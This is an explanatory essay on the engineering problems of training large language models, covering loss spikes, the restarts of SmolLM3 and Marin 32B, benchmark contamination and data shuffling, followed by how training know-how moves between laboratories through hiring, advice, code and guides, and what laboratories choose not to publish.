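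### Loss spikes in PaLM, OPT and BLOOM

The loss can also jump when the machines are healthy. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, collected loss curves from several large runs, including BLOOM's, and sorted the spikes by whether the loss recovers quickly, slowly or never fully. They warn that "understanding" in their title mostly means recognising patterns, since the explanations are often educated guesses. They usually suspect a stretch of bad text, either junk from the web or poorly shuffled text. The batch just before a spike can be as long as a book, and engineers who inspect it often find nothing odd because the trouble began many steps earlier.

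*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) recommends a restart when the loss jumps and fails to recover "over a certain period". It doesn't specify how long that is, which an engineer has to judge.

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained in 2022, had about twenty loss spikes despite gradient clipping, according to the summary in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026). The spikes came at irregular intervals, and Google never found the root cause. Each time, its engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the batches that followed, which worked. In *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) attribute the spikes to a bad combination of a batch and the parameters at that moment. Bad text would also explain why skipping batches worked, but if Bekman and Foreman are right, the same batch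 might have been harmless a week earlier, and cleaning the text wouldn't necessarily have helped. Falcon's developers counted nine spikes while training their models with 40 and 180 billion parameters.

OPT's trouble had more to do with its number format, FP16, which uses 16 bits and has a largest value of about 65,500, so multiplying 256 by 256 overflows. Very small gradients round to zero, so the program multiplies the loss by a large factor before it computes the gradients and divides the factor out afterwards. Whenever a gradient overflows, the program lowers the factor.

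Zhang and colleagues noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the loss-scaling factor collapsed towards zero and the outputs of the network's last layer grew sharply. This helped them choose better checkpoints to go back to, where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs shrank. They resumed from there at a lower learning rate, and the run usually recovered. Their published learning-rate chart therefore shows many manual changes. Early on, they also lowered the gradient-clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped.

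Other fixes were less effective. The team replaced AdamW with a much simpler optimiser, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the factor cured some divergences but not others. Before the run began, the team had also tried to prevent problems by removing parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because they caused gradient spikes in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

BLOOM's developers had their worst period before the main run, when they spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16 and it diverged every time. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* says that the teams behind Nvidia's and Microsoft's training software also advised against FP16 after training a 530-billion-parameter model. For the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, the developers switched to BF16, which covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but with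 fewer digits. The final run had one spike and recovered from it in 200 steps.

A report on BLOOM alone would make its training look easy. The format probably wasn't the only thing that mattered, because the team also cleaned its text much more thoroughly and added a normalisation step after the embeddings. As with Arcee's six measures, nobody knows how much each change contributed.

### SmolLM3's restart

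SmolLM3 trained on 384 H100s for nearly a month. Before the run was stable, the Hugging Face team had to deal with three faults that had not appeared in its ablations.

Throughput collapsed within hours of launch. The drops coincided with slow disk reads. The full 24 terabytes of training text had filled a shared storage system, which was therefore moving files to slower storage during training. The team copied the text to the local disks of every machine, but a replacement machine would then need an hour and a half to copy it from a neighbour before joining the run. So the team kept a spare machine with everything already loaded and used it for evaluations until it was needed.

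The sudden drops continued, and the engineers again suspected hardware. But they could reproduce the drops on any single machine, which ruled hardware out. One of the few remaining differences from the ablations was the planned number of steps, which had gone from about 32,000 to over 3 million. When they lowered it, the drops shrank. The data loader was building an index that grew with the number of steps, and short tests had never made the index large enough to matter. The team replaced the loader with the one from SmolLM2, the company's previous model.

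Throughput was now fine, but the loss was noisier. The replacement read each document in order, so one long, poor-quality code file could fill a whole batch. Somebody remembered a similar shuffling bug from years before. The machines were already booked, so the team chose the quick solution and shuffled the sequences on disk, which took about an hour.

The relaunched run looked good for two days, with the loss falling smoothly and benchmark scores rising. At about a trillion tokens, the team compared those scores with SmolLM2's at the same point in training. The new 3-billion-parameter model was behind, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a worse data mixture.

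The team had already tested its changes to the model's design and training text, so it turned to the training software. The most obvious untested difference from SmolLM2 was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across GPUs. SmolLM2 fit on one GPU, but SmolLM3 was too big, so each layer was split across two. The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's exact setup, once with the split and once without. The split version had a consistently higher loss and lower scores.

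They then compared the parameters of the two versions. When training starts, each GPU fills its part of the network with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Both GPUs were using the same seed, so their parts started out identical. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing parameters compute the same thing and receive the same gradient, so they tend to stay alike, and some of the network's capacity is wasted. The team fixed this within a day of noticing the gap by adding each GPU's number to the seed, which took a few lines of code. Afterwards, the split and unsplit versions matched.

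The small ablations had run without tensor parallelism. Those on the full 3-billion-parameter model used it, but their results still looked sensible because both models in each comparison had the same bug. It made both worse by a similar amount, so a comparison between, say, two data mixtures could still come out right. To find the bug, the team needed to compare against a model without it.

Hugging Face had SmolLM2's saved checkpoints to compare with its new model. It decided to restart training because the new model was on course to end up about as good as SmolLM2 at nearly twice the cost. A team training its first model would have seen a falling loss and rising scores, with no reason to think that either should have been better. Hugging Face advises such teams to ask the developers of an open model for checkpoints from partway through training.

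### Marin's first 80,000 steps

Marin's training run for its 32-billion-parameter model, over the summer of 2025, has the most complete public record. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that on most days one researcher kept the run going while working mainly on other projects. The run began on chips that Google could take back at short notice and moved to a reserved group after about 21,000 steps. The post says the chips were completely reliable, but Google makes them and donated their use.

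| Steps | Tokens (trillions) | What Marin was running | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–80,000 | 2.679 | Llama-style design | Kept |
| A few thousand from 80,000 | About 0.02 | Rebuilt optimiser state, then Muon | Discarded |
| 80,000–160,000 | 2.684 | Same model with QK-norm | Kept |
| 160,000–192,000 | 1.074 | First cooldown | Discarded |
| 160,000–192,000 | 1.074 | Second cooldown | Kept |

A batch of 8,192 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, has about 33.6 million tokens, so 80,000 steps come to 2.684 trillion tokens. The first phase's count is slightly lower because the batch was smaller for about 2,500 steps. The three phases that Marin kept total 6.437 trillion tokens.

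For about 70,000 steps the loss spiked far more often than in Marin's earlier runs, but it recovered quickly each time. Outsiders disagreed about whether the spikes mattered. The model was also performing better than Marin's other models at the same amount of computation, so the team kept going and looked for ways to make training more stable.

Tightening the gradient clipping at 56,400 steps didn't stop the spikes. The team then noticed that a jump in the size of the optimiser's update always came before a jump in the gradient. The two can behave differently because Adam rescales gradients. At about 72,200 steps the team began to limit the updates, cutting down any whose size was more than two standard deviations above the mean of the last 128. Marin also borrowed a rule from OLMo's developers that skips such a step. These measures may have made the spikes smaller, but the evidence is poor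 because somebody accidentally switched off the limit on updates between about 74,000 and 80,000 steps, just when the trouble got worse.

The run then had a loss spike that an informal write-up by Marin calls the "Bad Spike". The spike was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss settled at a higher level than before, and the writer did not know why. Skipping the step that triggered it didn't help.

The team went back to the checkpoint at 80,000 steps and rebuilt the optimiser's saved state, a fix it called "necromancy". It took the record of recent updates from the last good checkpoint so that the limit on updates would have sensible statistics from the start. The gradients calmed down for a few thousand steps, but then the spikes returned, which suggests that bad optimiser state was not the cause.

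Next, Marin replaced AdamW with Muon, keeping the parameters as they were. The loss was lower at first, but part of the network was still warming up its learning rate, which temporarily lowers the loss. Later the loss began to climb, and the team gave up on Muon. This is weak evidence about Muon in general, because Marin had kept a learning-rate schedule meant for Adam and had no time to tune a new one.

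### The switch to QK-norm

Marin's remaining option was to change the design. It kept the parameters and the optimiser's state from step 80,000 and added QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys so that attention scores can't grow without limit. It also raised the learning rate from zero again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped at first because every attention head had been trained with queries and keys of a different size, but the embeddings and feed-forward layers were still useful as they were.

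In its retrospective, Marin says the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens; its informal write-up gives 6.5 billion. Both figures are under 0.2% of the whole run. But 10 billion tokens is only about 300 steps, less than a third of the new warm-up, so the learning rate was still low, which temporarily reduces the loss. Marin notes this effect in the write-up and adds that the loss then settled slightly below its old path, so the recovery was real even if it took longer than reported.

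The spikes didn't come back in the next 80,000 steps, and Marin concluded that the instability came from attention. Restarting the warm-up might also have helped, and no run restarted it without QK-norm. But a new warm-up is very unlikely to have kept the loss stable for another 79,000 steps at the full learning rate, so QK-norm is by far the more likely fix.

The team had known about QK-norm from the beginning but said it was "too proud, too foolish to try" what others had learned, since its smaller model and a trial at 70 billion parameters had been stable. That was decent evidence, because the trial model was larger than the real one, but the trial was too short to show that the design would stay stable for 80,000 steps.

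### Why leaked questions lowered a score

Marin began the cooldown at step 160,000, after one pass through its main collection of web text. It lowered the learning rate over 32,000 steps and replaced 30% of the mixture with better sources. This had worked well for its 8-billion-parameter model.

The resulting model was generally good but did very badly on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems. It scored 54.7%, nearly 22 points below the weakest model Marin compared it with. When the team reformatted the same questions, the score looked much more reasonable. A model that can solve a problem shouldn't depend so heavily on the layout, so the team went through the training text.

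It found the GSM8K test questions there, in a file from a public collection of mathematical text. Marin had already changed its software to drop that file, but the cooldown used a copy of the collection that had been on the cluster since before the change.

Leaked questions normally raise a score, but Marin thinks they lowered this one because the leaked solutions were formatted differently from those in the standard test. GSM8K's original solutions contain calculator notes, which repeat each calculation in double angle brackets, and the leaked copies left them out. The model had learned the leaked version so well that it assigned the notes a very low probability. If the formats had matched, the score would probably have gone up, and the team would have had much less reason to investigate.

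The Marin team doesn't attribute all of the model's poor results to the leak. The model also did poorly on MATH, a set of harder problems, and the team has no reason to think those problems had leaked.

### A shuffle that was too regular

The second fault appeared near step 190,000. The training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the held-out loss didn't change. If the model had become unstable, both should have moved. Marin would normally see this pattern after changing the data mixture, but it hadn't changed anything.

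The explanation lies in how the program shuffled the text. To avoid storing a huge list, it calculated which item to read at position x:

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

N is the number of items, and a and b are fixed whole numbers. As long as a and N have no common factor, every item comes up exactly once. Suppose there are a million items and b is 0. If a is 381,967, the program reads items 0, 381,967, 763,934 and 145,901, which are far apart. If a is 3, it reads items 0, 3, 6 and 9, and goes through the collection in its stored order three times. If similar documents are stored next to each other, the model then gets a long stretch of one kind of text, then another.

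Marin draws from each source separately, so each source's share stayed constant, which hid the problem until then. The weak shuffle had been in use since the start of the run, so similar documents in one batch may have helped cause some of the early spikes, although the same shuffle caused no spikes once QK-norm was in place.

For the second cooldown, Marin switched to a Feistel shuffle, which comes from cryptography. It writes the position as a binary number, splits the digits into two halves, L and R, and repeats this step several times with a different key k:

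(L, R) → (R, L ⊕ F(R, k))

F is a function that scrambles R, and ⊕ flips each digit of L where the output of F has a one. Because R is unchanged, each step is reversible, and no two positions can lead to the same item. Neighbouring positions now end up far apart, and nobody has to choose a good value of a.

Marin went back to step 160,000, replaced the contaminated mathematics with another collection, and ran the whole cooldown again. These are some of the scores from its Marin model card:

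| Test | First cooldown | Second cooldown | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 54.7 | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 10.4 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 | 23.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.9 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

Both faults disappeared. But the 14-point rise on GSM8K can't all be attributed to removing the leaked questions, because Marin introduced the new mathematics collection and the new shuffle at the same time. Marin also added educational Python code partway through, which probably explains much of the gain in programming. The discarded cooldown used about 2 × 10²³ operations (by the formula C = 6ND), as much as all of SmolLM3's pretraining.

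### What a conventional paper would have left out

A conventional paper on this model would describe a 32-billion-parameter network with QK-norm, trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, and give the data mixtures and benchmark scores, including 69.1 on GSM8K. It might mention in a sentence that QK-norm was added halfway through training. A reader could copy the final design without learning about the spikes.

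The reader wouldn't learn why the team tolerated spikes for so long, or how it decided that one small jump was more serious than the larger ones before it. The paper would probably also omit the decision to keep 2.7 trillion tokens of training rather than restart, and the remedies that failed. Someone whose own run is spiking might then spend a week trying the same failed remedies. The paper would almost certainly leave out the first cooldown, as well as the reasoning that led from an oddly low score to an old file, and from two loss curves to a shuffling formula. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' OPT paper covers hardware failures, divergences and other mid-run changes in three paragraphs, while the logbook runs to 114 pages.

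It is harder to say how closely Marin's experience resembles that of closed laboratories. The same kinds of fault seem to affect everyone. PaLM's loss spiked repeatedly even though Google had ample money and experience, and the companies with the largest clusters still report chips that compute wrong answers. Bad shuffling caused problems for both Marin and Hugging Face, which use different software.

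Marin may have had trouble more often than other developers do. It had one full-time engineer, borrowed chips, and a policy of starting early and fixing problems on the way. It expects its first model at each new size to need changes mid-run. A company that had already trained several models of similar size would have tested more beforehand and would have curves from those runs to compare with. Moonshot and Arcee both reported runs of over 15 trillion tokens without a loss spike, though developers have more reason to mention a clean run than a messy one. Marin's own experience was very different a year later, when its run with 535 billion parameters went almost exactly as forecast.

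## How practitioners learn what is not published

Marin published its mistakes, but a team whose loss is spiking usually needs help with a problem that nobody has written up. It can hire someone who has seen the problem before, ask around, borrow another team's code or work through a guide. Hiring takes weeks or months, but it brings in judgement that isn't written down anywhere. Someone can copy a settings file in a minute, but may never learn why its values were chosen.

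### Changing jobs

Thinking Machines Lab shows how quickly people with rare experience can move between companies. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the start-up in February 2025 and brought about 20 OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict, a business news site. Several of them had led the post-training of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that four co-founders left within a year. The table also includes Sam Schoenholz, an early employee.

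| Person | Earlier employers | Left Thinking Machines | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, OpenAI | October 2025 | Meta |
| Barret Zoph | Google, OpenAI | January 2026 | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind |
| Luke Metz | Google, OpenAI | January 2026 | OpenAI, then Meta |
| Sam Schoenholz | Google, OpenAI | January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI | July 2026 | Reportedly OpenAI |

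*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) lists money, computing power and unclear product plans as likely reasons for the January departures from Thinking Machines. Two of the three who left that month stayed at OpenAI for only about seven months. Meta hired Luke Metz (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*), and Zoph returned to Google, where his career in AI had begun (机器之心, 2026, *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了*). Tulloch was leaving Meta by September, after waiting for the launch of its Muse models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

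Reporters can trace who moved, but finding out which methods they took with them is much harder. Most of these people were known for post-training, so their moves are weak evidence about pretraining. Thinking Machines released its Inkling model after the January departures, so it evidently still had enough people who knew how to train a model. When someone leaves, the old employer loses only the know-how that nobody else there has learned.

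People who leave a lab together probably take more know-how with them than they would if they left separately, because they already agree on how to test a change and which results to believe. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, map about 60 prominent people and the roughly 40 organisations they connect, with OpenAI at the centre. The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic around the end of 2020 included Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, as well as Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws. Fletcher and Khan think the scaling-law work became the basis of Anthropic's own strategy. That work was already public when the group left, so Anthropic gained people who had done it rather than exclusive access to the results. The map mostly covers leaders and leaves out the engineers who restart failed runs.

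### What leavers may carry and what a new team can use

American law generally lets employees take their skill and general knowledge of the field to a new job, but not their old employer's trade secrets. A secret is usually still protected if the employee memorised it instead of downloading it. The line between skill and secrets is often unclear. Apple is suing OpenAI over what it allegedly got from Apple employees during recruitment. California, where many of the laboratories are, doesn't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor.

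What an engineer remembers from her last employer may be of limited use to her new team, even when she is free to share it. Suppose she remembers that the best learning rate there was 0.001 at a width of 5,120. That number may well be a trade secret, and it is of little use to a team with a different optimiser or batch size. Even with the same optimiser, the µP rule would halve it for a model twice as wide. Her habit of checking the size of the optimiser's updates before a spike is ordinary skill that she can take to any employer, but it only helps if her new colleagues record those sizes. Marin, for example, had to add much of its monitoring after the trouble began.

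Knowing what failed may be the most valuable thing a researcher brings when she changes employers. If she has seen a promising idea fail in a large run, she can save her new team weeks by steering it towards something else. Knowledge of a failed experiment can also be a trade secret, but it would be very hard to prove that someone used that knowledge by not suggesting an idea.

*AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of AI workers who changed jobs in the United States, finds that companies with a flat, lean organisation gain more from hiring them.

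### How often people move

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 60% went to three direct rivals (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI).

DeepMind probably didn't run short of specialists in language and multimodal models, though it may have lost experience. Zeki reported a net loss of expertise in this area because 19.2% of leavers specialised in these models, compared with 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, and at that rate it would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. The newcomers wouldn't have replaced the experience of people who had worked on several generations of models.

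Turnover was already high before that. The investor SignalFire found that OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it hired over two years and Anthropic had kept 80% (Fortune, 2025).

The broadest study is *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used 535 million employment records to map moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of companies that hired the most took 73% of the people moving from AI jobs in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But the group of companies at the centre of the network kept changing. In the United States, about 27% of them left that group each year, compared with under 10% for other kinds of job. The data cover companies such as Walmart and JPMorgan and end in 2022, so they provide little evidence about frontier laboratories today. The study also counts moves but doesn't measure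 what people taught their new colleagues.

Experienced researchers have also moved out of universities. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift towards the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. To learn from someone who has trained a large model, a student is now more likely to need a job at one of those firms.

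### Asking around

Asking for advice takes hours or days. In late spring 2025, Percy Liang, one of Marin's leaders, posted a plot of the spiking loss of its 32-billion-parameter model, and many people responded. According to Marin, some told the team it was already doomed, others hedged, and several people the team trusted said privately that things were probably fine. Marin later thanked advisers including Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Elie Bakouch of Hugging Face.

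Neither the advisers who thought the Marin run was doomed nor those who thought it was fine were quite right. The finished model beat OLMo 2 32B on average, but by step 80,000 the spikes had become too serious for the team's defences. The advisers were mostly judging from the same curve, which didn't show what caused the spikes. Someone whose own runs had always recovered from spikes would naturally expect Marin's to recover too, even if the two models differed in a way that mattered. The advisers did agree that a spike that never fully recovers is a bad sign, and they seem to have been right, so their advice was most reliable in the extreme case, although the team needed it least there.

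The most specific tip came from Luca Soldaini, whom *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists among the core developers of OLMo 2. He suggested skipping a training step when the optimiser's update is unusually large. Marin modelled its version on OLMo's and set the cut-off at two standard deviations above the recent average. If update sizes followed a bell curve, this would also skip about one healthy step in 44. Marin reports that this and its other filters made the spikes less severe but never eliminated them.

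The tip may have worked better for OLMo 2 because that model already had QK-norm, the change that eventually fixed Marin's run. A rule for skipping occasional bad steps could be enough for a stable design but fail on an unstable one. Soldaini's advice was easy to try and probably sound for OLMo 2, but nobody could tell from the rule alone that it might depend on another part of the model.

News of research also travels between companies that are supposed to keep secrets from each other. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works outside the AI companies, says he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and sometimes hears what sound like important leaks. But insiders can misjudge how far a secret has spread. Buck was told that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about using reinforcement learning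 to train models to reason step by step.

### Beliefs that failed a test

As people repeat advice, they tend to leave out the conditions under which it holds. For example, Marin's public list of experiments includes the verdict "Llama3 tokenizer is the best." The list links to the test behind it, so a reader can look up which tokenizers the team compared and on what text. Someone who repeats the verdict in a chat will probably omit those details.

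Several common beliefs were reasonable conclusions from someone's experience but failed under other conditions. Sharing keys and values between attention heads seemed harmless until someone tested it on long texts. Making code a quarter of the training text lowered SmolLM3's English scores, and the widest search for duplicates brought almost no improvement to FineWeb.

Kaplan's team wrongly advised putting most extra compute into a bigger model. The advice came from a careful paper by a leading laboratory and went uncorrected for two years, partly because hardly anyone could afford to train hundreds of models to check it. DeepMind's explanation of the mistake lasted another two years before Porian and colleagues showed that it was mostly wrong too. A mistaken belief about the final weeks of a very large run could easily last longer, since even the companies that can afford such a run rarely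 repeat one just to check a belief.

### Copying code

Code is the most exact of these channels. Nvidia released Megatron-LM in September 2019, as the program behind a language model with 8 billion parameters that was too large for one chip. It popularised the form of tensor parallelism that many later teams used. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function f to each number in the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix B. Megatron-LM gives one chip the left half of A's columns and the top half of B's rows, and gives another chip the rest:

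f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip works out one of the two terms on the right, and the chips communicate only once, to add them. If the program split A by rows instead, the chips would also have to communicate before applying f, to add their results, because f(a + b) is not generally equal to f(a) + f(b).

A paper can explain that in a paragraph, but the code also contains details that a paper would probably leave out. Megatron-LM gives chips that share a layer different random seeds by adding the chip's number and an arbitrary constant, 2718, to the seed. SmolLM3's training software lacked this precaution when its developers had to restart. According to a comment beside the constant, the number is just for fun and any positive value will do. A similar note that precision didn't matter could have helped the laser builders who tried to machine their electrodes precisely.

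OpenAI had not released the software it used to train GPT-3, and Megatron-LM provided much of what other developers needed. Meta used Megatron-LM's method of splitting layers for OPT-175B. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, combined Megatron-LM with Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which saves memory, to train GPT-NeoX-20B, and BLOOM's developers used a similar combination. Sid Black, one of GPT-NeoX's main developers, found both tools frustrating and slow to extend but was glad to have them because Megatron-LM was so fast.

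A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 said that with the Megatron code and enough money, a high-school student could do it. That may be true of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Meta's experienced engineers had the same code when they trained a 175-billion-parameter model, and they still needed at least 35 manual restarts. BLOOM's developers also had it, but their 104-billion-parameter trial runs diverged every time. The code covered how to divide the work between chips, but not what to do when the loss diverged. Using it did mean they could ask the teams behind Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, who could warn them about FP16.

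Anyone who reuses code inherits its faults as well as its fixes. If a popular library has a silent bug, the teams using it can't find the bug by comparing results with each other.

### Reading a settings file

The settings file that comes with an open-weight model is a page or so long, and it is enough to rebuild the architecture. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, a width w of 5,120, eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, and a feed-forward width f of 27,648. Those numbers give the size of each layer:

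parameters per layer = 2w² + 2w(8 × 128) + 3wf

In each layer, attention has about 52 million plus 10 million parameters and the feed-forward part has about 425 million, for a total of about 488 million. Sixty-four layers have 31.2 billion parameters, and the embeddings and output layer bring the total to about 32.5 billion. Someone planning a similar model can work out how much memory it needs and see that 87% of each layer's parameters are in the feed-forward part.

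The file contains no explanation of why f is 27,648, which is 5.4 times the width. Marin took its dimensions from OLMo 2 32B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, which is older than both, has the same ones. Alibaba may have tested 5.4 against other ratios or picked it to reach a convenient total size. By the time Marin adopted the ratio, two successful models had used it, but Marin mentions no public argument for it. Their success is still a decent reason to use it, because it shows that a model with those dimensions can train well.

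The Marin team benefited from settings files a second time when it took QK-norm from the design of Qwen3. The open-weight model gave the team a tested design when it needed one, although Alibaba has not released the data or code behind the model.

### Guides

In its *Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face has tried to write down what engineers usually learn on the job about training models on many chips at once. The guide is 30,000 words long and is based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 GPUs and a year of GPU time, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. It comes with two code collections, a simple one for learning and another for real training runs. The Decoder also reports that employees with this kind of experience often get large offers from competitors.

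If "a year of GPU time" means one GPU running for a year, the experiments averaged about two GPU-hours each. That is long enough to measure the speed and memory use of many ways of dividing a model between chips, but far too short to show what happens to a model after a month of training. The *Smol Training Playbook*, published later in 2025, partly fills that gap by describing one complete run, including the order in which its engineers ruled out possible causes of problems.

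Guides are useful for learning about known faults and what to check first, but less useful for recognising a fault in a new setting. For example, Hugging Face published the *Ultra-Scale Playbook*, which covers tensor parallelism at length, in February 2025. A few months later, it lost a trillion tokens of SmolLM3's training to a bug in its own tensor parallelism, even though its engineers understood the method as well as almost anyone outside the large companies. They found the bug by comparing the new model with an older one, which required old checkpoints that a guide cannot provide.

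### Speed contests

Keller Jordan's modded-nanogpt contest deals with a smaller problem much more rigorously. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as they can. The starting program took 45 minutes, and within a year the record was under three minutes. Each record comes with its code and logs, and contestants have to repeat the run often enough to show that the result wasn't luck.

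A three-minute attempt takes 0.4 GPU-hours, while SmolLM3's standard ablation took about 288, or 720 times as much. People can therefore check a claim on the day someone makes it, which almost never happens with advice about large runs. Muon spread this way, first as code that broke records and only later through reports from large laboratories. Marin also drew on the contest when explaining why it wanted a better shuffle, citing the speed runs' finding that it helps to reduce variation in the gradient from batch to batch.

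The contest can't show whether a trick still works in a longer run or a larger model. A change that cuts ten seconds from a three-minute run might also make attention scores grow so slowly that nobody would notice for tens of thousands of steps. Muon, for example, needed two additions before Moonshot could use it at scale. The contest's record also contains far more successes than failures, so newcomers may repeat failed experiments that regular contestants know to avoid.

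### How much do insiders know that others don't?

Buck and Anders estimate the advantage of working inside a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Buck asks how many months of future public and semi-public information, including rumours, would be worth as much to him as the private information he would get as an employee. He guesses 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the company staff he asked, but he isn't very sure and would like someone to do a proper survey.

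Buck values information by how much it helps him make AI safer, and he thinks insiders' main advantage is knowing how companies train models to behave well and prevent misuse. He considers new algorithms and architectures the least important category, partly because they rarely change what he believes about the risks. Someone who wanted to train a competitive model would value the same secrets quite differently. Buck also talks to company staff regularly, so the figure would be higher for a researcher who doesn't.

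He does argue that companies have few important training secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite being trained with less compute and worse data. He concedes in a footnote that distillation, training on the outputs of stronger models, makes the developers of open models look more advanced than they are. Readers who replied to Buck and Anders disagreed about how to interpret this, and one called the claim about open models basically false. The reader argued that developers of open models concentrate on coding and similar tasks, that their models lag much further behind on other tasks, and that leaked test questions inflate their scores. But the reader agreed that the companies have little secret knowledge and attributed most of their lead to compute.

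Another reader thought that companies have kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that know-how flows much more freely between companies than from them to everyone else. That would fit the hiring figures, since most people who leave DeepMind go to a handful of rivals. But the reader couldn't reconcile this with open models being so close to closed ones. Perhaps distillation helps open models more than Buck allows, or the open models are worse than they look, or the secrets don't matter very much.

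Some evidence points towards the last of these. Kahn and Goldman note that DeepSeek and Moonshot have built competitive models without hiring from the same pool of people as the American companies. Access to former OpenAI or DeepMind staff is therefore not essential, although DeepSeek and Moonshot could also learn from papers, released code and the outputs of other models. According to Buck and Anders, DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people had expected, including employees of American AI companies. Those employees knew their own companies' secrets but overestimated how much other companies needed that knowledge.

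The clearest example of a secret that did matter is the Chinchilla result. Buck and Anders write that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about it before DeepMind published it on 29 March 2022. BLOOM's developers did not know about it when they began their main run on 11 March. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, about two per parameter. With the same compute, they could have trained a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, the ratio that the 20-token rule recommends. Because the run was under way when the paper came out, they could only add 25 billion tokens of repeated text at the end.

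They might not have changed course even with a warning, because they wanted to match GPT-3's size and had only about a third of the text the smaller model would have needed. But a warning would have let them make the choice knowingly. Insiders could have given it in one sentence, since the result takes no skill to understand.

Insiders also have an advantage that sharing documents wouldn't remove. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) point out that insiders work with models months ahead of the public ones. One reader replied to Buck and Anders that someone who could read everything inside a laboratory would still learn less than someone who could run experiments there and question the people who had run earlier ones. The same reader warned that employees who are sure their company has the answer may ignore outside research that points somewhere else.

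## What laboratories withhold and how they protect it

Frontier laboratories used to publish far more about training than they do now. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has a table of the shape, batch size and learning rate of eight models. The largest had 96 layers, a width of 12,288, batches of 3.2 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 0.00006. A second table gives the data mixture, 60% of which was filtered Common Crawl. OpenAI withheld some things, including the training code and which books it had used. Google's PaLM paper of 2022 was about as specific, and it reported the run's loss spikes.

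The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, is about 100 pages long and mostly covers test results and risks. It omits the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, and gives almost no detail about the training text. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". OpenAI did disclose that it had accurately forecast the final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Competitors learned that such a forecast was possible, but not how to make their own runs as predictable.

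In May 2023, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. Meta's first LLaMA paper, published that February, listed seven sources of training text and the share of each. Meta's Llama 2 paper, published in July, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data.

The main Chinese developers disclose more about design than about data. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, gives the architecture, learning-rate schedule, batch sizes and GPU-hours, but little about where its 14.8 trillion training tokens came from. Its cost estimate of under $6 million excludes the cost of all earlier research and ablations. Alibaba's Qwen3 report gives the number of layers and the approximate number of training tokens, 36 trillion. It says the team used scaling laws to choose hyperparameters, but does not give the values.

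### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Thirty-four questions cover the data, computing and other resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored each answer separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then object or add information. That last stage raised scores by nearly 10 points on average, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

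These are the results for nine of the companies on the subjects that matter most for reproducing a model:

| Company | Overall score | Acquiring data | Properties of the data | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
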